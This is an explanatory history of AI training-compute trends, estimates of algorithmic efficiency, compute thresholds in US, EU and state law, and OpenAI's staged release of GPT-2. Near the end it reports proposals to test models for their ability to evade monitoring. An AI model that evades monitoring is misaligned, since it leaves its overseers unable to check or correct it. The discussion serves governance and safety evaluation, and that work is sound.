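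Garfinkel was right that the growth was unsustainable, but the slowdown in AI progress has not arrived. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before it. The method is prone to falsely detecting accelerations, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a marked slowdown.

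### Why later studies found slower growth

The 3.4-month doubling trend appears to have ended with the last systems in OpenAI's study. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that OpenAI's GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Over the 31 months between the two, doubling every 3.4 months would have produced an increase of about 550-fold.

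Sevilla and colleagues compiled estimates of training compute for 123 important systems going back to 1952. For 2012 to 2022, they found a doubling time of 5.7 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,500-fold at that rate, compared with about 200,000-fold at the 3.4-month doubling time reported in "AI and Compute".

The gap comes mainly from the data after 2017, not from OpenAI's small sample. When the same researchers limited their data to the period that OpenAI had studied, they had 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI had, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. So Amodei and Hernandez had described those years quite accurately.

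From December 2017 to early 2022, the doubling time was 4.5 months, so growth was faster within each of the two periods than over the whole decade. This is possible because the trend line for the second period starts at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, well below the 10^21 FLOP where the first one ends. DeepMind had used far more compute on its Go programs than other developers were using on anything, which raised the end of the first line. The typical system that followed used much less compute.

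Sevilla and colleagues therefore preferred to treat the data as two trends. The compute used to train ordinary systems had doubled every five or six months throughout. From late 2015, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo, a few large companies also trained systems that used 10 to 100 times as much, and compute for these larger systems doubled only about every ten months. A single trend line that runs from the ordinary systems to the larger ones is too steep. Selecting systems for their high compute, as OpenAI did, makes this more likely because the larger systems then make up much of the sample.

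Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of this explanation. They chose the systems in the large-scale group by intuition and found a statistical rule to justify the choice afterwards. With only 16 systems in the group, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 8 to 17 months.

They thanked Hernandez and Clark for their help, and several of them later founded Epoch AI, which maintains the most widely used data on training compute. This is a documented link between OpenAI's study and the figures that policymakers consult today, when some laws depend on a model's training compute.

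### The same result from less compute

OpenAI said that compute, data and better algorithms drive AI progress, and "AI and Compute" measured only compute. Two years later, OpenAI published a companion study on algorithms, "AI and Efficiency". The full paper is Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020).

Researchers usually report progress as a higher score, which mixes the effect of better algorithms with that of more compute. Hernandez and Brown instead measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed score. They used the score of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained newer networks from scratch, stopped each one when it reached that score, and counted the operations up to that point.

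By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. It used half as many operations for each pass through the images and needed about four passes instead of 90, or 22 times fewer. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper over that period, so algorithms had contributed more than chips.

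Other tasks gave different rates:

| Task | Reduction in compute | Period | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images as well as AlexNet | 44-fold | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Recognising images as well as ResNet-50, a better network from 2015 | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |

The figure for Go reflects one laboratory improving its own program, so it is probably a poor measure of progress across the field. The main result also depends on training choices. AlexNet's makers trained it for longer than necessary, and stopping after 62 passes through the data would have given almost the same accuracy and reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their weights during training, which often made those networks look two to four times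 more efficient.

A more important limitation is that the method can underestimate progress. It can only start counting once some system has reached the fixed score, so it misses the advances that made the score possible. Hernandez and Brown suggested that simply enlarging an earlier game-playing program until it could match AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

Hernandez and Brown combined the two studies to estimate the growth in "effective compute". By 2018 the largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute and algorithms were 25 times as efficient, which together gave a 7.5 million-fold increase. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of the paper, because it assumes that efficiency gains in recognising photographs carry over to games and language. Such gains help to explain why AI kept improving after the growth in compute slowed.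 They also make any given ability cheaper to reproduce each year, including for people who could not have afforded to produce it first.

### Both trends in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The estimates of the past eight years compare as follows:

| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
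|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 high-compute results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 91 important systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Training compute doubled every eight months on average between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run by then would have taken nearly 3 × 10^31 FLOP, more than 50,000 times what Grok 4 used.

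Higher spending still accounts for most of the growth. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and that chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, which together produce roughly a fivefold annual increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those figures cover all of the company's work, including serving customers, so they are not comparable with Carey's $20 billion for one experiment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes another limit on growth, the supply of chips. It argues that the top laboratories have been able to grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. Once their share is large, they can grow only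 as fast as the supply, and speeding that up would be hard because the industry already invests almost $1 trillion a year.

Training compute no longer rises steadily from one new model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less total compute in 2025, mainly by using more compute in the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training. Kaplan added that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high.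 If outsiders have also overestimated the compute used for other companies' recent models, training compute may have grown more slowly than the fivefold a year that Epoch AI estimated.

Estimates of efficiency are far less certain. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time amounts to growth of about 1.7-fold a year. By early 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a figure of threefold a year, and Ho and colleagues now put the rate at about sixfold. These studies cover different tasks and use different methods, so the rising estimates do not prove that progress in algorithms has sped up.

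Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its algorithms b:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, so differences in capability should come only from compute. The average k was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. With a year's gain, a developer can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

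The weakest part of the estimate is k, which is based on three families of four models each. One family gives a saving of fourfold a year and another gives 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied their own figures for efficiency and compute growth. Doing the same with a sixfold efficiency gain and fivefold growth in compute suggests that effective compute grows 30-fold a year, though across the full range for efficiency it could be anywhere from fivefold to 250-fold.

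The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave a still higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, replied that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Any later model that matched them with a normal amount of compute would look like a breakthrough. This is a good reason to prefer the lower figure for the best developers' progress, though the higher one may better describe how quickly the compute needed to catch up with an inefficient rival falls.

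Experts also disagree about whether compute or better algorithms matter more. Epoch AI describes AI progress as dominated by scale, whereas Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource". The two are hard to separate because many algorithmic improvements help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A laboratory with little compute would gain almost nothing from it and might never notice that it worked.

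## How did training compute become a basis for regulation?

By late 2026, the European Union, California and New York all had laws that used training compute to identify the most powerful AI models. OpenAI's studies had helped make it a standard measure of AI. OpenAI staff also co-wrote a 2023 paper that gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a legal threshold, three months before the US government chose the same number. But other researchers and US export-control officials had also come to see computing hardware as the easiest part of AI to regulate. Algorithms have since improved so much that many leading models fall below the US threshold.

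### From a trend line to a policy argument

Amodei and Hernandez had measured how fast the largest training runs were growing, but not how much better a model became with more compute. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from January 2020, supplied that relationship. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish were the lead authors, and Amodei was one of their eight colleagues. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. As long as nothing else held the model back, such as a shortage of text, its loss L depended on its training compute C:

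L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The pattern held while compute grew more than a million-fold.

This made compute useful to a regulator, because a developer decides how much to use before training begins. A government could therefore identify a model that was likely to be unusually capable before anyone had run it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes compute thresholds as "relying on scaling laws" in this way. The reasoning is incomplete, because the formula predicts loss, and nobody has a comparable formula for a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, let alone for the harm it will do.

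Lennart Heim connected the measurements to policy in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of online essays. He started from OpenAI's 2018 figure and then considered how governments might use compute to steer AI. Heim later worked with Sevilla on the 2022 study of compute trends.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest statement of the idea. Five of its 19 authors were at OpenAI: Girish Sastry, Miles Brundage, Cullen O'Keefe, Richard Ngo and Sarah Shoker. Gillian Hadfield and Shahar Avin, who had worked on earlier reports in this history, also contributed. Sastry had helped write the 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute", and the 2024 paper cites the original study.

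### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI, for four reasons:

- **Detectability.** A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide.
- **Excludability.** A chip is a physical object that only one customer can have, and a seller can refuse to supply it. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a file of weights.
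- **Quantifiability.** Engineers can count chips and measure their speed. There is no such unit for the skill of a research team.
- **Concentrated supply.** A few companies dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that regulates those companies reaches almost everyone who trains a large model.

The United States had already used the second and fourth properties. In October 2022 it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making them. Those rules limit who can obtain hardware, whereas a compute threshold uses the third property to determine which models or developers have legal duties.

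Sastry and colleagues wrote that they held significantly different views on the specific measures in the paper, which ranged from reporting rules to chips that officials could disable remotely. They warned that such measures could invade privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommended that regulators leave small-scale computing alone and revisit their thresholds periodically.

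### How a threshold works

For a language model, the operation-counting formula in "AI and Compute" becomes very short. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter, another name for a weight, takes part in about one multiply-and-add step for each token. That step counts as two operations, and the backward pass triples the total, so:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

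A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is six times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the American threshold of 10^26. Training the same model on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and put it above both.

The rule needs adjusting for many recent models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. If the model above used 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token, training it would take only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. So a developer cannot tell from a model's size alone whether the law applies.

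### The laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. It required companies to notify the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model above that threshold, and to share the results of their red-team tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had yet reached 10^26, but one appeared to exceed the biological threshold.

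The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. At a third of its maximum speed, the share OpenAI assumed in 2018, it would take about five weeks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model is not capable enough to pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold.

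California first tried to use a compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill initially covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute counted under SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training run.

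New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same definition. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this revenue test replaced one based on compute.

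| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Notify the government of training and share red-team results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025 |
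| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, with 72 hours to report most incidents | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These state laws may not last in their present form. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. In November, US Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says would set a federal floor for AI legislation.

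### Objections and replies

A fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the figure the *International AI Safety Report* used in early 2025. A capability that required 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would then require about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Developers could train the equivalents of 2023's most dangerous models without crossing any threshold.

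Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, which made fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). In her view, governments had overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale.

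Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much training compute. One way is distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. New York's original act covered some distilled models, but the amended definition does not mention them. The new definition counts later training of an existing model, but not the compute used to train a separate model whose outputs served as training data.

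A developer can also let a finished model work for longer on each problem. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. A regulator could add the compute from each use to the total, but then the same model might be regulated for one customer and exempt for another. Ord also noted that extra computing time stops helping after a while, and that a model of GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase.

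Some critics have the opposite worry, that thresholds will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill, which sets a threshold of 10^25. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Both complaints can be true, because as chips become cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold can cover more ordinary models while missing some dangerous ones.

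Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points and make more modest claims for them. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), called compute thresholds "one tool among many". They argued that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, and supplement it with capability tests. They also suggested further study of effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms.

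The main argument for keeping compute in the law is that a developer knows how much a model will use before training it. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and the results then depend on the testers' skill. A compute threshold is reasonable if crossing it only obliges a company to file reports and run tests, because the burden of covering a harmless model is then modest. This reasoning does much less to answer the objection that dangerous models can fall below the threshold, because a regulator who relies on the threshold will never examine them.

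Lawmakers can change the compute threshold, and California's anticipated the need to. According to a statement of support included in an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 would let the attorney general adjust the bill's scope as technology developed. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, so legislators must vote again to update it.

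### Kaplan's statement of December 2026

Kaplan, a lead author on the scaling-laws paper and by then Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. This is the best evidence that the threshold is now too high. Anthropic had expected otherwise in early 2025, when it told a commentator quoted by Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

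Kaplan also argued that training compute had become a much worse guide to a model's abilities than the model's loss after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

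Anthropic could still fall under the state laws, because the disclosure covers only "most" models. A commenter replying to backslashN on LessWrong thought that the largest, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded the compute threshold. A single model above the threshold would make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one, so it would have to publish a safety framework. But the laws require a report only when a company releases a model above the threshold, so a weaker model from a less efficient company could need a report when a stronger Claude model did not.

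Anthropic has an interest in this debate. It has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, 机器之心 reports, and Kaplan's figures support that position. A lower threshold would cover smaller competitors, as Sacks complained, but also more of Anthropic's own models. It would not necessarily bring strict rules. Hashim (2026) judged the company's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

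Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits. Each laboratory would agree not to train past a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limit would apply to loss, which the 2020 formula predicted from compute, instead of to compute itself, so developers could no longer use better algorithms to stay under it.

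But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's combined index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for it. Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning, alongside tests of finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

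All of these alternatives need far more cooperation from companies than counting operations does. However, a company's total compute or spending may remain a good sign of whether it is at the frontier, even when the size of a single training run is not. The revenue tests in California and New York are a crude step toward using such company-wide measures. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), one question California must still settle as it puts SB 53 into practice is which companies the law should cover.

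### How much of this came from OpenAI?

Heim, Sevilla and Sastry all cited or built on OpenAI's studies in later research on compute governance. The studies' link to the laws is less direct. Sastry and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, after Biden's order and after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so it cannot have inspired either threshold.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, an earlier paper from July 2023, is a better candidate. Brundage and O'Keefe were among its many authors, and it gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of where a government might draw the line. Biden's order used that number in October. The match is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because 10^26 was also an obvious choice. The largest known models of 2023 had used a few times 10^25 FLOP at most, so anyone who wanted a power of ten that exempted existing products would have arrived at 10^26 independently.

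The states probably took their figure from Biden's order. The order, SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act all use the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which several drafters are unlikely to have invented separately. California's explanations do not mention OpenAI. An analysis for the California Assembly traces SB 53 to a report by a working group that Newsom set up after his veto. The supporting statement justified the threshold by noting that companies that reach it spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

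The interest in hardware had several other sources. Sastry and colleagues credited Tim Hwang as one of the first to point out the role of compute in AI governance. His *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in March 2018, two months before "AI and Compute". The US government had restricted exports of fast computers since the Cold War, so the idea did not have to come from an AI company. Ben Buchanan, whose 2020 paper described AI as a "triad" of data, algorithms and compute, was also advising the White House on AI when Biden signed the order.

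OpenAI's most likely contribution was therefore to measure the compute used to train each model. Amodei and Hernandez did this in their study, which led others to collect such figures for hundreds of systems. By 2023 officials could look up the training compute of existing models and set a threshold above it. Other rules covered hardware: export controls apply to chips, and the cluster rule in Biden's order applied to data centres. Without OpenAI's work, governments would probably still have regulated AI hardware, but they might have set their limits by chip speed or data centre size.

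## How did the staged release of GPT-2 work, and did it delay anything?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, beginning with the smallest version and studying its effects before publishing a larger one. For about six months, nobody could freely download a model roughly as good as the full version. Then two students published a copy, and OpenAI waited another two and a half months before releasing the original. During this period, OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2, but it found no reliable way to detect text that GPT-2 had written.

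Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's private deliberations comes from Shevlane's interviews, in which the company's staff speak under pseudonyms. Shevlane declared a conflict of interest because he became a research scientist at DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, in April 2022, after drafting his dissertation but before making the final additions. Four of the 42 interviewees worked at DeepMind or elsewhere in Alphabet.

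### The decision inside OpenAI

The Malicious Use of AI report asked in February 2018 whether researchers should sometimes delay publication. One of its authors at OpenAI told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on questions like this and that acting on them was harder. GPT-2, which OpenAI developed that year, gave the company an opportunity to act.

Staff tried out GPT-2 as it trained. A senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron remembered asking colleagues whether they should worry about what amounted to deepfakes for text. Some colleagues wanted OpenAI to hold the model back until after the US midterm elections in November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good the model had become. Cameron posted the results to colleagues without picking out the best ones, and their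 concern grew.

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron expected AI to improve quickly and thought researchers would need several years to get used to publishing more cautiously. If they waited until a model was obviously dangerous, they would have no practice. Withholding GPT-2 was therefore partly symbolic, as a second member of the policy team confirmed.

Competition determined the timing. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that other laboratories would soon have similar models and release them in the usual way. If OpenAI wanted people to discuss the risks first, it had to raise them before anyone else published.

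### The announcement and the four releases

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, along with the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

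The announcement included samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had picked by hand. For the best-known sample, OpenAI supplied the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 wrote a continuation featuring a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. About half of the model's attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

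OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few organisations would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the matter. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

The February announcement did not mention releasing the larger versions one by one. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it published the second version. So the company worked out at least part of the procedure as it went along.

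| Release date (2019) | Parameters as first published | Corrected figure | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | 100% |

OpenAI corrected its parameter counts during 2019, so the smallest version appears as GPT-2 117M in some accounts and GPT-2 124M in others.

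### Learning from a smaller model

People usually learn how a technology affects society only after it has spread too far to control, a problem that Shevlane traces to the sociologist David Collingridge. With staged release, OpenAI hoped to learn sooner by releasing a small model, watching what people did with it, and using what it learned to decide when to release the next one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, describes the purpose as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

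In May, OpenAI said that before publishing the second version it had considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of model, how much human help this took, what uses had appeared, how strong the demand was for beneficial uses, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as this 355-million-parameter version, so publishing it would add little risk.

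A weakness of this method is that criminals may ignore a small model because it writes badly, so their lack of interest is weak evidence of what they would do with a better one. OpenAI itself thought misuse would be more likely once such models became more reliable and coherent.

Watching the public releases was therefore not enough, and OpenAI gave a few outside groups early access to the larger versions. By August it had four partners:

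- **Cornell University** studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people.
- **The Middlebury Institute of International Studies** studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2.
- **The University of Oregon** developed tests for bias.
- **The University of Texas at Austin** studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after someone had trained the model further on specialised text.

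Each partner signed a non-commercial agreement that, according to Shevlane, forbade them to use the model outside the agreed project or pass it to anyone else. OpenAI gave partners either the model itself or a secure interface for generating text. It also published the agreement so that other laboratories could adapt it.

Researchers without a partnership got about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's output for each model size at each setting. They could use these to study detection and bias, but they could not test the larger models with their own prompts.

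OpenAI's small policy team still had to do much of the work. Cameron recalled that in April 2019 a colleague pointed out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested how credible people found GPT-2's news articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, to imitate a disinformation campaign run by people with help from AI, so the 72% reflects GPT-2's writing combined with human selection.

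In a later survey, the Cornell researchers compared the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model.

Whether that difference is real depends on how many people answered and how much they disagreed. If, for example, 200 people rated each model and their scores had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of

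2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2 points

On these assumptions, the final step, from 6.72 to 6.91, is about as large as the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The previous step, 0.65 points, is more than three times as large and would probably reflect a real improvement.

OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter version by then, so it was only asking how much harm the full model would add. That question is sensible for a single decision, but over a long series of releases a laboratory could approve every step because it was small and still end up publishing a model much more dangerous than the first.

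OpenAI trained a program to distinguish the full GPT-2 model's output from the human-written web pages in the model's training data. The program caught about 95% of the machine-written text. In August, the company had estimated that a website would need a detector with 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

Suppose a website has a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones, so only about one in six flagged posts would be machine-written. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, so about nine in ten flagged posts would be machine-written.

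Attackers could also make GPT-2's text harder to detect by sampling from a wider range of words, or by training the model further on a particular kind of writing. OpenAI usually sampled each word only from the most likely candidates. As Shevlane explains, the resulting text never contains a very surprising word, a pattern that a detector can pick up. Output from larger models was also harder to detect, although detectors improved when OpenAI trained them on that output.

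OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but it found no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The Middlebury researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. The experiment did not show that any extremists had used GPT-2.

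Meanwhile, people had found legitimate uses for the smaller versions. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) mentions programs that completed code, helped with grammar or answered medical questions.

The research on bias was the least developed. OpenAI looked at how GPT-2 wrote about gender, race and religion, but the tests were qualitative and, by its own account, not comprehensive. It used the results in a model card, a short document that warns users about a model's limitations. It also called for common standards, because researchers had no agreed way to study bias in language models.

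### Who reproduced GPT-2?

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, 2019). He assumed that it needed ten times the computing of its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained on eight graphics chips for a month. Renting 80 chips for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after mistakes. Buying eight chips and a computer would cost about $20,000, but training would take ten months. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

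#### Grover

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, needed about that long. It began work in April and published Grover, a model similar to GPT-2, in late May. The team had trained Grover on news articles so that a user could supply a headline and a web address and get a matching story. In the team's tests, people found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

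The team followed OpenAI in withholding its largest text generators, but it published all the training code and gave the largest model to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names online. An impostor could probably have passed this check. The team also published detectors based on the same models, which Zellers considered an adequate defence. In September it released the largest generator too, on the grounds that similar models were already public.

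#### Connor Leahy

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours and around $43,000 worth of computing, most of which he could not have paid for himself. OpenAI's published code had supplied roughly 80% of what he needed. Leahy suspected the company of hoarding its work out of greed, and its secrecy had made the project more attractive to him.

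Clark called Leahy the next day and described in more detail how propagandists might use the model. Leahy accepted this but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who agreed that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. But the researcher worried that AI developers would one day build something dangerous, and would be less likely to take the time needed to make it safe if they expected others to rush ahead of them. This persuaded Leahy at once, and he kept the model to himself.

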